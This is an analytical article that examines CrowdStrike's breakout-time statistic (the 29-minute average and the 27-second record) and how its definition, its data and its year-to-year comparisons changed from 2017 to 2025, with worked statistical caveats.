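# The 29-minute average and 27-second record for breakout time in CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report

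## What breakout time measures

Criminals who broke into computer networks in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first system they controlled to a second, down from 48 minutes in 2024, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*. The fastest took 27 seconds.

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose main product, Falcon, monitors customers' computers for signs of an intruder. It has published a breakout time figure every year since 2018. In the post announcing the latest figure, CrowdStrike (2026) defined breakout time as "the period between initial access and lateral movement onto another system". Initial access is the moment an intruder first gains control of a machine or account in the victim's network. Lateral movement is the step from there to other systems in the same organisation. The 29-minute average covers only what CrowdStrike calls eCrime, meaning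 intrusions for money, and excludes espionage by states.

### From the first machine to the second

Most of the intrusions behind the figure are interactive, or hands-on-keyboard, meaning that a person types commands inside the victim's systems.

An intruder may get in by sending a deceptive email, exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing server, logging in with a stolen password, or telephoning an employee while posing as the IT department (known as vishing). Some buy their entry from access brokers, criminals who break into organisations and sell the access. Breakout time is measured from the moment one of these methods works, and the machine the intruder then controls is called the beachhead host.

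That machine is "almost never" the one the intruder is after, Scott Taschler of CrowdStrike said when the measure was new, so the intruder explores the network. CrowdStrike's *What is Lateral Movement?* lists ordinary Windows tools that help with this. Netstat shows the machine's current network connections, and PowerShell, a command-line tool, can show which other machines the current user is allowed to administer. Next the intruder needs credentials that will work elsewhere. A program called Mimikatz pulls passwords out of a machine's memory. Another technique, "pass the hash", lets an intruder log in with the scrambled form of a password without learning the password. Breakout time ends when the intruder uses a working login to connect to another machine, often through remote-desktop or file-sharing services that administrators use every day.

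Breakout time does not include the time spent on later stages of an attack. After breakout, the intruder repeats the cycle from machine to machine until they find valuable data. They then copy the data out of the network (exfiltration), encrypt it and demand a ransom, or do both.

In a 2020 case described on the blog of CrowdStrike's threat-hunting team, OverWatch, criminals compromised a vulnerable SharePoint document server at an American engineering firm. They explored it with PowerShell and made preparations typical of a ransomware attack. They then used valid credentials and a remote-administration feature built into Windows to move to numerous other machines. The first evidence of malicious activity on a second host appeared 4 minutes and 7 seconds after they compromised the server.

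CrowdStrike's description of where the interval ends has varied somewhat. CrowdStrike (2018) first described breakout time as the time intruders take to "jump off the initial system they compromised". The 2026 report describes movement from the foothold "to high-value assets", which would often take longer. The one-line definition and the SharePoint case both suggest that the interval ends when the intruder reaches any second system.

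### Why the second machine matters

When CrowdStrike introduced breakout time, its co-founder and then chief technology officer, Dmitri Alperovitch, described it to a reporter as the time defenders have to contain an incident before it becomes a breach (Kerner, 2018, *CrowdStrike Reveals Time to Breakout as Key Cyber-Security Metric*).

Breakout time matters because an intrusion is easier to contain before it spreads. While the intruder holds one machine, a defender can disconnect that machine, rebuild it and change the passwords of whoever used it. An intruder on several machines often has more than one way back in, so blocking one achieves little, and the defender has to work out everywhere the intruder has been. CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021) describes this as the difference between minor cleanup and a serious disruption with drawn-out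 forensic work. The company based its 1-10-60 rule on this reasoning. The rule calls for detecting an intruder within one minute, investigating within ten, and isolating or removing the threat within sixty. Because the average breakout time is now 29 minutes, a team that uses the full hour is too slow to stop the average criminal intruder from spreading.

Duo's *Attackers Move Quickly, Defenders Need to Keep Up* points out that defenders who fail to contain an intruder before breakout can still stop the attack or limit the damage.

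CrowdStrike also claims that breakout time is a good gauge of an intruder's skill. Alperovitch argued for this in CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019). The case for ranking groups by breakout time, rather than by the sophistication of their malicious software or the number of zero-day exploits they use (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about), is that anyone with enough money can buy a zero-day exploit but still needs a crew able to work quickly inside an unfamiliar network. Breakout time covers most of that work, from the first exploration to the theft of credentials. Adam Meyers, who heads the division that contains OverWatch, went further in the press release of CrowdStrike (2026), calling breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed".

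Alperovitch acknowledged that a short breakout time may reflect a badly defended network rather than a fast intruder. He argued that such differences should even out because the groups CrowdStrike tracks attack many industries and regions. This is a fair argument for comparing the speed of groups that attack similar victims. It is weaker for comparing one year with the next, because many intruders can switch to softer targets or easier ways in at the same time. CrowdStrike also sells products for stopping intruders before they break out, which is no reason to doubt its timings but is worth keeping in mind when the company interprets them.

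### Sensors, hunters and spiders

CrowdStrike collects data from login systems, cloud services and Falcon sensors, which are small programs on customers' laptops and servers that record events such as a process starting or a network connection opening. OverWatch analyses 7 trillion events a day, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026. Automated systems help sort these into about 14 million leads a day, which result in about 36,000 notifications and alerts to customers a year. OverWatch also calculates the average breakout time, according to CrowdStrike's *2023 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2023).

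A second team, CrowdStrike Intelligence, tries to establish who was responsible. It gives each group it can identify a two-word name, and the second word is an animal that stands for a country or a motive. SPIDER means criminals, PANDA means China, BEAR means Russia, KITTEN means Iran, and CHOLLIMA, a winged horse of Korean legend, means North Korea. By the end of 2025 the company tracked 281 named groups, along with 150 clusters of activity not yet tied to one. CrowdStrike observed 198 intrusions that year by PUNK SPIDER, which it ranked as the most active of the criminals who attack large organisations with ransomware.

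### Which intrusions can enter the average

The 29-minute average covers only some of what OverWatch finds. It excludes state groups because it is a figure for eCrime, though the earliest averages combined state groups and criminals. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025) narrowed the description further by giving its average for "interactive eCrime intrusions", which excludes fully automated attacks.

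An intrusion with no lateral movement has no breakout time. This perhaps mattered little in 2018, but some of the fastest criminals of recent years have not needed a second machine. In a 2024 case, a group that CrowdStrike calls CURLY SPIDER talked a victim into granting remote access and planted a hidden account for later use, all on one computer and in under four minutes. OverWatch blocked the account before the group could go further. SNARKY SPIDER, active in the year to June 2026, took over employees' single sign-on accounts, which open many online services with one login, and went from takeover to data theft in under five minutes. CrowdStrike says that intruders who steal identities this way can reach sensitive data without moving laterally. Taschler's "almost never" no longer holds for such groups, and the average leaves out these intrusions, so their speed does not lower it.

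The average also leaves out intrusions that defenders stop on the first machine, so it can fall when defenders improve, even if intruders get no faster. Suppose three intruders would need 10, 30 and 80 minutes to break out, an average of 40 minutes. If defenders learn to remove anyone still on the first machine after an hour, the slowest intruder never breaks out, and the average for the other two is 20 minutes.

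Breakout time can be calculated only when the start of an intrusion is known. The OverWatch blog gave its average for criminal intrusions "where breakout time was able to be derived", and CrowdStrike kept that condition in its report on 2021, according to IT World Canada's *Hackers move from initial compromise to a second host in 90 minutes*. The condition may not remove cases at random. An intruder who exploits a server leaves a fairly definite starting point, while one who logs in with a valid password may look like an employee for some time. If a broker broke in and sold the access, the start could be either the broker's entry or the buyer's. Jennifer Ayers, then head of OverWatch, suggested in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike report says breakout time for threat actors is increasing* that handovers between groups with different jobs could add delays, so at least some of the early timings may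 have included time spent waiting for a handover.

Machines without a sensor make both the start and the end of the interval harder to establish. CrowdStrike calls them unmanaged systems, and they include many firewalls, contractors' computers and employees' own devices. Its hunters routinely find lateral movement that began on a host without a Falcon sensor. If that host was the true beachhead, the start time may be unrecoverable. If analysts mistake the first monitored machine for the beachhead, they start the clock late and time a later hop. Intruders also seek out unmanaged systems. In one incident in mid-2025, SCATTERED SPIDER used an unmanaged virtual machine to copy the database that holds an organisation's Windows accounts and password data. The group did this within three hours of getting in and touched only one monitored machine in that time.

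### Other clocks, and what an average hides

Breakout time is easy to confuse with dwell time, an older measure that runs from an intruder's entry to the victim's discovery of the intrusion. In the early 2010s, dwell times were often hundreds of days. Breakout time ends with an action by the intruder, whether or not the victim has noticed the intrusion, so an intruder can break out in ten minutes and then go unnoticed for half a year.

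Time to exfiltration starts at the same moment as breakout time but stops when data begin to leave. It can be shorter than breakout time, and it can be measured in intrusions that have no breakout. The 2026 report gives the timeline of an intrusion at an American law firm by CHATTY SPIDER, a group that takes data only from the beachhead host and the shared folders it can reach. The group persuaded an employee by telephone to let it in through Quick Assist, a Microsoft tool for remote help. At 2 minutes 44 seconds the intruders ran a file-transfer program, but a firewall blocked it. Ten seconds later they opened Google Drive, and just after four minutes they began trying to move files there. OverWatch detected them before they had finished. The intrusion was as urgent for the firm as any breakout, but the 29-minute average doesn't include intrusions that stay on the beachhead host.

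"Average" ordinarily refers to the mean, which is the sum of all the times divided by the number of cases. The median is the middle time when they are listed in order. For five breakouts of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 250 minutes, the mean is 60 and the median is 15, because one slow intruder raises the mean sharply but barely affects the median. Breakout times seem to vary widely. In 2020 the average for criminal intrusions was over an hour, but in 44% of them the intruder broke out in less than 30 minutes. Dwell time is usually given as a median, which is another reason not to compare it with breakout time.

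An average can also move because of a composition effect, in which the mix of cases changes but nothing changes within any group. CrowdStrike's average for all intruders rose from just under two hours in 2017 to about nine hours in 2019. The company attributed the rise mainly to a large influx of criminals, who were less skilled than the state groups already in the count. The average can also fall without any group working faster, if slow criminals give up or quick ways of breaking in make up a larger share of the cases.

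## From 2018 to 2025: how the figure moved

CrowdStrike's yearly averages form two separate series. The 2017 to 2020 averages cover all the intruders the company could time, including state groups, while those from 2021 onwards cover only criminals. CrowdStrike also published a criminals-only average for 2020 of about an hour and a half, compared with about four and a half hours for all intruders. Comparing the all-intruder average for 2020 with the criminals-only average for 2021 makes breakout times appear to fall by almost two-thirds, although criminals got slightly slower between those years.

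Each Global Threat Report comes out early in the year and covers the year before, so the 2019 report contains the average for 2018. CrowdStrike's Threat Hunting Report comes out in late summer and covers the twelve months through June.

| Period measured | Published | Average | Fastest case | Intrusions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | 1 h 58 min | – | All |
| 2018 | 2019 | 4 h 37 min | – | All |
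| 2019 | 2020 | 9 h | – | All |
| 2020 | 2021 | 4 h 28 min | – | All |
| 2020 | 2021 | Just under 1 h 38 min | 4 min 7 s (a published example, perhaps not the fastest) | Criminal |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | 2021 | 1 h 32 min | – | Criminal |
| 2021 | 2022 | 1 h 38 min | – | Criminal |
| July 2021 to June 2022 | 2022 | 1 h 24 min | – | Criminal |
| 2022 | 2023 | 1 h 24 min | – | Criminal |
| 2023 | 2024 | 1 h 2 min | 2 min 7 s (as usually quoted) | Criminal |
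| 2024 | 2025 | 48 min | 51 s | Criminal |

### When state groups were in the average

CrowdStrike published its first average breakout time, 1 hour 58 minutes for 2017, in a report that eWEEK covered on 26 February 2018. The average was based on the incidents CrowdStrike had observed, and the report drew on 30 trillion security events from 2017.

The average for 2018 was more than twice as long, at 4 hours 37 minutes. Jennifer Ayers of OverWatch told TechTarget that the increase was "a good thing". She thought handovers between groups might add delays, and she also pointed to more intrusions by slower groups and better security software on customers' machines. Better defences can shorten the average, but they can also lengthen it by slowing some intruders down.

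CrowdStrike also used the 2018 data to rank intruders by speed for the first time. Russian state groups took 18 minutes 49 seconds on average. North Korean groups took 2 hours 20 minutes, Chinese groups 4 hours and Iranian groups more than 5 hours. Criminals were the slowest, at nearly 10 hours.

Dmitri Alperovitch wrote that the Russian groups' lead surprised even CrowdStrike. He thought the North Korean result reflected almost 20 years of aggressive hacking. The ranking covers only intrusions in which CrowdStrike detected lateral movement and knew who was responsible, presumably a small part of the more than 30,000 breach attempts it counted as stopped that year. Alperovitch also warned that groups within a category varied widely. CrowdStrike had grouped all criminals together for simplicity, and some were much faster than 10 hours.

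The average rose again in 2019, to 9 hours. CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) attributed the rise to an influx of slower criminals, which changed the mix of attackers, and added that the company's data on state groups did not suggest any major change.

The published numbers mostly support this. Criminals must have made up less than half of the intrusions timed in 2018, because a larger share would have pushed the overall average above 4 hours 37 minutes even if every state intrusion had been as fast as the Russian ones. In 2019 criminals accounted for 69% of the interactive intrusions that OverWatch could attribute, according to CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report 2021* (2021). At that share and 2018 speeds, the overall average would have been at most about eight and a half hours. The actual average was half an hour higher, so either criminals slowed down a little in 2019 or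 they made up an even larger share of the intrusions with a measurable breakout.

In 2020 the average fell by half, to 4 hours 28 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020*. A later post on the OverWatch blog gave the 2020 average as 4 hours 37 minutes. That is also the 2018 figure, so it may be a mistake, though OverWatch may have recalculated. The nine-minute difference doesn't affect the trend.

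The fall is harder to explain by a change in who was counted. The criminal share of attributed intrusions rose again in 2020, to 79%. If criminals had still needed 10 hours, the average should have gone up, so they must have become much faster.

### The switch to criminals only

In the OverWatch post, CrowdStrike put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2020 at roughly an hour and a half. If this is comparable with the 2018 ranking, criminals became about six times faster in two years, a bigger change than all the later falls combined.

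Part of this speed-up may come from whether analysts measured breakout time from an access broker's entry or from the buyer's. Access brokers were becoming more important in these years. CrowdStrike has not said that its practice changed, but a few cases that included a wait of weeks between the two entries could raise an average by hours.

The state groups, on the other hand, seem to have become much slower. If 79% of the timed intrusions in 2020 were criminal and took about an hour and a half, the others must have averaged around 15 hours to bring the overall figure to 4 hours 28 minutes. Two years earlier, no category of state groups had averaged much more than 5 hours. The estimate is rough, because the mix of timed intrusions may differ from the mix of all intrusions, and a few state intruders who waited for weeks could account for most of the 15 hours. But it suggests that the 2019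 ranking, which placed criminals last, was out of date by the end of 2020.

The mix of state groups may be one reason. In the year to June 2021, over half of the state intrusions that OverWatch tracked came from China, and only a small share came from Russia, whose groups had been the fastest in 2018. Param Singh, then vice president of OverWatch, said his team mostly protects corporations, which interest Chinese economic spies more than Russian political spies.

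In September 2021, CrowdStrike's *Adversaries are Accelerating Targeted Access to Critical Networks 3x Times Faster* (2021) announced an average of 1 hour 32 minutes and called it "a threefold decrease from 2020", without mentioning that the new figure covered only criminals while the 2020 figure covered all attackers. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike threat report* repeated the comparison in its headline as a fall of 67%. The average for criminals alone had changed by a few minutes at most since 2020.

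CrowdStrike's *2022 Global Threat Report* (2022) gave the average criminal breakout time for 2021 as 1 hour 38 minutes, which IT World Canada described as slightly above the 2020 average. An infographic for the report summarized the result as "Breakout time remains under 2 hours".

The switch also makes it pointless to compare the ends of the two series. The figures for 2017 (1 hour 58 minutes) and 2021 (1 hour 38 minutes) are only 20 minutes apart, but between those years the overall average more than quadrupled and then halved, and criminals went from the slowest category to one that could break out in an hour and a half.

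### From 98 minutes to 48

From 2021, where the chart in the 2026 report starts, the yearly figures are at least nominally the same measure. CrowdStrike gives the average breakout time for criminal intrusions as 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. The average fell by 14%, then 26%, then 23%, so it halved in three years.

The Threat Hunting Reports give different numbers because they cover different months. The average of 1 hour 32 minutes announced in September 2021 covers July 2020 to June 2021, half of which falls in 2020 and half in 2021. A year later, CrowdStrike (2022) announced that the criminal average had fallen to 1 hour 24 minutes, from the 1 hour 38 minutes in its latest Global Threat Report. Both periods include the second half of 2021, so the 14-minute difference must come from replacing the first half of 2021 with the first half of 2022. If each half-year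 contained the same number of cases, breakouts were on average about 28 minutes faster in the first half of 2022 than in the first half of 2021.

A change that large within a year is a reason for caution about small movements. Between 2020 and 2021 the criminal average varied between about 90 and 98 minutes with no clear trend, depending on which twelve months CrowdStrike counted. The average for the whole of 2022 was again 84 minutes, so the September 2022 announcement and CrowdStrike's *2023 Global Threat Report* (2023) described largely the same fall, which shouldn't be counted twice.

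For some of these periods CrowdStrike also published the share of criminal intrusions with a breakout in under half an hour. The share fell from 44% in 2020 to 36% in the year to June 2021 and 30% in the year to June 2022, even though the average breakout time was falling.

This is only possible if the slower cases got much shorter. If breakouts of under half an hour took 15 minutes on average, the rest would have averaged about two and a half hours in 2020 and just under two hours in the year to June 2022. Slow criminals may have learned to work faster, or defenders may have caught more of them on the first machine, which removes them from the average. The fall up to mid-2022 is therefore poor evidence that the best criminals were speeding up, although people usually read it that way.

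The fastest breakout times did get shorter. The 2020 case against an engineering firm took 4 minutes 7 seconds. The fastest case usually quoted for 2023 took 2 minutes 7 seconds, and for 2024 CrowdStrike reported one of 51 seconds, according to Hurley, a reporter at IT Brew. But we would expect some fall even if criminals had not changed, because the record can only go down and more cases mean more chances to break it. OverWatch identified about 65,000 potential intrusions in the year to June 2021 and more than 77,000 in the following year.

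The criminal average leaves out many intrusions because nobody knows who carried them out. In the year to June 2022, OverWatch attributed 43% of interactive intrusions to criminals, 18% to state groups and 1% to hacktivists, who attack for political causes, while the remaining 38% had no known motive. Many of these were probably criminal too, and intruders whom defenders remove within minutes leave less evidence of who they were. If the unattributed intrusions differ in speed from the attributed ones, better attribution alone would change the average.

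### The causes CrowdStrike gave

CrowdStrike has offered a different explanation for nearly every change. After breakout time fell in 2020, Tom Etheridge, who ran its services division, told Infosecurity Magazine that criminals could easily get malicious software for each stage of an attack. He also blamed overworked security staff and older antivirus programs, which look for the signatures of known malicious files.

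OverWatch put more weight on how criminals had organised themselves. In ransomware-as-a-service, a developer supplies the ransomware and other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks. Access brokers can handle the break-in for them. CrowdStrike thought this specialisation was probably making intrusions faster, and that ransom money was paying for further improvements. This is compatible with Ayers's point about delays, because dividing the work saves time once the next group is ready to start, but lengthens the breakout time if analysts count the wait between groups.

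Singh gave SearchSecurity two reasons for the supposed 67% fall in 2021. One was ransomware-as-a-service, which now let criminals buy tools instead of building them. The other was "big game hunting", CrowdStrike's term for ransomware attacks on large organisations, for which criminals had developed more powerful tools and methods. These are reasonable explanations for why criminals had become faster since 2018, but they can't explain a drop between 2020 and 2021, because breakout time hardly fell between those years on a like-for-like basis.

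Purchased access and stolen passwords became prominent in the report on 2022. CrowdStrike found more than 2,500 advertisements by access brokers that year, 112% more than in 2021. Many brokers sold passwords collected with information stealers, programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. A working password can shorten a breakout considerably, because intruders normally spend much of that time finding credentials for a second machine. An intruder who arrives with an administrator's login may be able to skip that step.

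SCATTERED SPIDER and SLIPPY SPIDER, two groups that CrowdStrike first named in 2022, got past login checks by deceiving people. Both used vishing, SIM swapping (moving a victim's phone number to a SIM card the criminal controls) and MFA fatigue (sending an employee login requests until the employee approves one). Vishing was still in use in 2024, as in the CURLY SPIDER case.

CrowdStrike listed brokers, stolen passwords and vishing alongside the shorter breakout time, but didn't show how much each contributed. Measuring that would require separate averages for intruders who bought access, phoned an employee or exploited a flaw in a server. If each average had stayed the same while the faster methods became more common, the fall in the overall average would be another composition effect.

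None of these explanations involves criminals using AI. In the two Threat Hunting Report announcements, AI comes up only as a feature of CrowdStrike's own products, and in the summary of the report on 2022 it does not come up at all. By then the criminal average had already fallen from nearly 10 hours to 84 minutes. According to Hurley, Adam Meyers told reporters in February 2025 that criminals were "iterating faster" than many of the companies they attacked, but that remark does not explain what made them faster.

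CrowdStrike often presents the growth of malware-free detections alongside the fall in breakout time. In 2020 it defined malware-free attacks as those whose first step does not write a file or part of a file to disk. These include attacks that log in with a stolen password and use the victim's own tools, and attacks that run malicious code only in memory. The 2026 report puts the malware-free share of detections at 51% for 2020, 62% for 2021, 71% for 2022, 75% for 2023 and 79% for 2024.

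It is unclear when this series starts. The 2020 report gives the share as 40% for 2018 and 51% for 2019, but later reports give 40% for 2019 and 51% for 2020. The 2020 report came out too early to include a full year of 2020 data, so either CrowdStrike shifted the first figures by a year at some point, or it revised the 2019 share and then happened to get 51% again for 2020. The rise to 79% may have taken five years instead of four.

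Some of the yearly figures also cover only a few months. The 62% for 2021 is for the fourth quarter, according to IT World Canada. In September 2021, CrowdStrike put the share for the previous three months at 68%. The share evidently varies within a year, but the increase from about half to about four-fifths is far too large to be noise.

The malware-free share is only loosely linked to breakout time. It rose by 11 points between 2020 and 2021, when criminals got slightly slower, but by only 8 points between 2022 and 2024, when their average breakout time fell from 84 minutes to 48. The share also covers all detections, including those of state groups and of intruders who never reached a second machine. It supports the view that intruders were relying less on malicious files, which older antivirus programs are best at catching, but it isn't evidence that this made breakouts shorter.

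### How the average overtook the 1-10-60 rule

Alperovitch proposed the 1-10-60 rule when the average breakout took nearly two hours, so a team that removed intruders within the rule's sixty minutes had almost an hour to spare.

That margin never applied to the fastest intruders. In 2019 Alperovitch warned that if a team took an hour to deal with Russian state hackers, the hackers might already have broken out. By the averages he had just published, the team would be about 40 minutes late. He advised organisations to base their targets on the groups likely to attack them.

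Criminals' average breakout time fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022 and 62 in 2023. It first dropped below an hour in the data for 2024, which CrowdStrike published in February 2025.

This assumes that all three limits run from the start of the intrusion. CrowdStrike's wording could also mean that the steps follow one another, with one minute for detection, ten for investigation and sixty for removing the intruder, or 71 minutes in total. The average breakout time for 2023 was already shorter than that.

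Either way, the average is a lenient test. In 2020, four years before the average fell below an hour, 44% of criminal breakouts took less than half an hour, so a team that used its full hour would have been too late to stop them. On its *What is Lateral Movement?* page, CrowdStrike still tells readers that they have roughly two hours and gives the average as 1 hour 58 minutes "last year", although the page now carries an advertisement for the 2026 report.

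Most organisations were already far from meeting the rule. In a survey CrowdStrike published in 2021, respondents estimated that they would need 146 hours to detect an intrusion, up from 117 hours in 2020, then another 11 hours to understand it and 16 to contain it. The total is a little over a week, about a hundred times the average breakout time for criminals that year.

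## The February 2026 report: 29 minutes and 27 seconds

The *2026 Global Threat Report*, which CrowdStrike published on 24 February 2026, covers breakout time in less than one of its 58 pages. A chart shows the average for criminal intrusions falling from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2025, which CrowdStrike describes as "roughly a 70% reduction".

Most of the other statements about speed are in the foreword, where CrowdStrike's chief executive calls speed "the defining characteristic of intrusion". The foreword describes the drop to 29 minutes as "a 65% increase in speed from the prior year". It also gives the 27-second record and mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes.

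### A 65% rise in speed is a 40% fall in time

The 65% and the 70% measure different things. Average breakout time fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, a drop of about 40%. Because speed is the inverse of time, criminals were about 65% faster (48 divided by 29 is 1.655).

Some coverage confused a 65% increase in speed with a 65% reduction in time. Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Analysis Paints Worsening Cybersecurity Picture* (2026) called the drop to 29 minutes "a 65% year-over-year reduction", which would have brought the average down to 17 minutes. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) called it "a 65% improvement", which could mean either. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026) reported the change correctly, using CrowdStrike's wording.

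Average breakout time fell by 69 minutes from 2021 to 2025, with 19 of those minutes coming off in 2025. CrowdStrike's percentages can make it look as if nearly all of the fall happened in 2025, because they give the one-year change as a 65% increase in speed and the four-year change as a 70% decrease in time. Measured as speed, the increase was 65% in 2025 and 238% since 2021.

CrowdStrike's press release also misstated a percentage from the report. According to the report, the number of zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before public disclosure rose by 42%. The press release instead said that "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure", and SecurityBrief repeated the error.

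The table works out each year's change from the averages in CrowdStrike's chart.

| Year | Average | Minutes less than the year before | Fall in time | Rise in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 min | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 84 min | 14 | 14% | 17% |
| 2023 | 62 min | 22 | 26% | 35% |
| 2024 | 48 min | 14 | 23% | 29% |
| 2025 | 29 min | 19 | 40% | 65% |

The 2025 fall was the largest by some way in percentage terms, but the average fell by more minutes in 2023. Whether 2025 broke with the trend depends on whether the trend is measured in minutes or percentages. Between 2021 and 2024 the average fell by almost 17 minutes a year, and another 17-minute fall would have brought it to 31 minutes in 2025, close to the actual 29. A constant percentage is the more sensible assumption, though, because an average that keeps falling by 17 minutes a year would reach zero in 2027. The average fell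 by about 21% a year from 2021 to 2024, and another 21% fall would have brought it to 38 minutes. Even a repeat of 2023's 26% fall would have brought it only to 35.

By this estimate, the 2025 average was about 9 minutes lower than the earlier trend predicts. If whatever shortened breakouts before 2025 continued to do so at the same pace, a new cause in 2025 would account for only those 9 minutes of the 19-minute drop. The 9-minute figure is rough because the trend is based on only three yearly changes.

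The share of malware-free detections rose from 79% in 2024 to 82% in 2025, a small increase for the year in which breakout time fell most steeply. The two were also only loosely connected in earlier years.

### What the average can hide

In a hypothetical set of ten breakouts, nine taking 10 minutes and one taking 200, the average would be 29 minutes. A defender who planned around that average would be too late in nine of the ten cases.

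A few very slow breakouts can also account for a large change in the average between two years. If 99 breakouts averaged 29 minutes and one more took 32 hours, the mean for all 100 would be 48 minutes. Without the slowest case, the mean would drop from 48 minutes to 29, the same fall as in 2025. Among 1,000 breakouts, it would take ten 32-hour cases to have the same effect.

The report does not give the number of breakouts CrowdStrike timed. PUNK SPIDER's 198 intrusions suggest that the total was at least several hundred, though some of those intrusions may have had no measurable breakout. The report also omits the median, any measure of spread, and the share of breakouts under half an hour, which CrowdStrike published for 2020 and for the two years to June 2022. A median would be especially useful because, if it also fell by about 40%, a handful of slow cases could not explain the drop in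 the average.

A composition effect is harder to rule out. As a second illustration, suppose there are only two kinds of criminal group: fast ones that break out in 15 minutes and slow ones that need 60. If the fast groups' share of breakouts rises from 27% to 69%, the average falls from 48 minutes to 29, even though no group has become faster.

A jump in the fast groups' share from 27% to 69% in a single year would be remarkable, so a change in the mix is unlikely to explain the whole drop in the average, but it could explain a good part of it. If the share rose only to 50%, the average would fall to 37.5 minutes, which is more than half of the drop.

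The mix of criminal intrusions changed in 2025. PUNK SPIDER's total was 134% higher than in 2024, which implies about 85 intrusions in 2024. Incidents involving fake CAPTCHA lures rose 563%. These lures are web pages that imitate a "prove you are human" test and trick the visitor into running malicious software. CrowdStrike does not publish breakout times by group or method of entry, so these changes could have raised or lowered the average.

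The 2026 edition is also less clear than the 2025 edition about which intrusions it counts. The 2025 edition gave an average for "interactive" criminal intrusions, but the 2026 edition drops that word. Including automated attacks would probably shorten the average. CrowdStrike's separate Threat Hunting Report first included them in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), so the February average probably excludes them, though the report doesn't say so.

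Intrusions that begin with an online account pose a different problem. The report gives a timeline of the SCATTERED SPIDER incident from mid-2025, in which the intruders called a help desk to get an employee's password reset and logged in to the employee's Microsoft account within 15 minutes. During the next 45 minutes they moved to a virtual desktop, a Windows machine that staff use over the network. Between an hour and a half and three hours after the call, they switched on the unmanaged virtual machine they used to copy the account database.

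If the Microsoft account counts as the beachhead, the intruders broke out when they reached the virtual desktop, between 15 minutes and an hour after the call. The breakout took at least half an hour, and perhaps well over two hours, if the virtual desktop is the beachhead instead. CrowdStrike does not say which rule it uses. The choice matters more as criminals rely more on stolen accounts, because a change in the rule, or in how often analysts need it, could change the average by itself.

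### The 27-second breakout

CrowdStrike's web page for the report leads with the 27-second record and mentions the 29-minute average only further down. Some readers have mistaken the record for the norm. A tourism industry website lists the report with the subtitle "breakout time falls to 27 seconds". IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds* described an attack "spreading across a network in just 27 seconds", though at that point the intruder may control only two machines out of thousands.

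CrowdStrike has not disclosed who carried out the 27-second breakout, how they did it or whether they used a script. The name PUNK SPIDER appears beside the figure on the web page, but it probably labels a picture, since OPERATOR PANDA similarly appears beside a statistic that covers all Chinese groups. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes* (2026) quoted Adam Meyers repeating the average and the record, again without details of the case.

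Those details would affect what defenders should learn from it. Twenty-seven seconds is very little time to explore an unfamiliar network and steal a password. The intruder may have arrived with a working administrator's login and the address of a second machine, perhaps from an access broker, in which case the remedy is to make stolen logins harder to use. A prepared script may have carried out the intrusion, and then only an automatic defence is likely to be quick enough. The first compromised machine may also have had no sensor, so that CrowdStrike's analysts timed a later move between machines.

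Measurement errors affect a record far more than an average. If an analyst places the start of one intrusion a minute too late, the average hardly changes, but a breakout of 87 seconds becomes one of 27. The shortest time in a large collection is also more likely than most to contain such an error, because the error makes the recorded time shorter.

The 27-second record is also weak evidence about ordinary intrusions. In a set of 100 breakouts, replacing one of 29 minutes with one of 27 seconds lowers the average by only 17 seconds.

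The record can depend heavily on how many breakouts are timed. Suppose one breakout in 500 takes less than half a minute, and this rate never changes. A company that times 100 breakouts has an 18% chance of seeing one that fast, while a company that times 1,000 has an 86% chance. CrowdStrike reports that interactive intrusions kept increasing in 2025, so it probably had more chances to see a very fast breakout than in 2024.

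The record fell 47%, from 51 seconds in 2024 to 27 seconds. That is close to the 40% fall in the average, but it compares only two intrusions. Meyers told CyberScoop that he expects the fastest attacks to come down to seconds or even milliseconds. The record may well fall that far, and it could do so while most criminals still take a quarter of an hour.

### Four minutes at a law firm

Directly below the breakout chart, CrowdStrike shows a timeline of CHATTY SPIDER's intrusion at an American law firm. The group mainly attacks law firms, usually by calling employees and persuading them to install a remote-management program. This time the group used Quick Assist, and the timeline starts when an employee granted access to a workstation.

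At 2 minutes 11 seconds the intruders opened Privnote, a website for notes that delete themselves after being read. They may have used it to pass a link or instructions to the workstation. At 2:24 they downloaded WinSCP, a legitimate file-transfer program, which the firewall blocked at 2:44. They had Google Drive open by 2:54, started going through the workstation's files and folders at 3:16, and began moving data at 4:03.

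The foreword's claim that the theft began "within four minutes" is slightly inaccurate. The only attempt inside four minutes failed, and it came half a minute before the intruders started looking through the files. The second attempt began three seconds after the four-minute mark. The law firm had very little time to react either way. The intruders got around the firewall in only ten seconds, which suggests that they had a fallback ready.

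The report is less clear about how the intrusion ended. CrowdStrike says OverWatch detected the activity before the theft was complete, but on the timeline the intruders keep moving data to Google Drive until 1 hour 25 minutes 45 seconds, more than 80 minutes after they started. The report gives neither the time of detection nor the amount of data that left the firm, so the intruders could have taken anything from a few files to most of what they wanted.

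This group does not move beyond the beachhead host and its shared folders, so the case is not a breakout and is not evidence for the 29-minute average. It does show why using that average as a deadline is dangerous. A security team that removed the intruders after 28 minutes would have acted within the average breakout time, but the intruders would already have had 24 minutes to copy files.

### Who can check the figures

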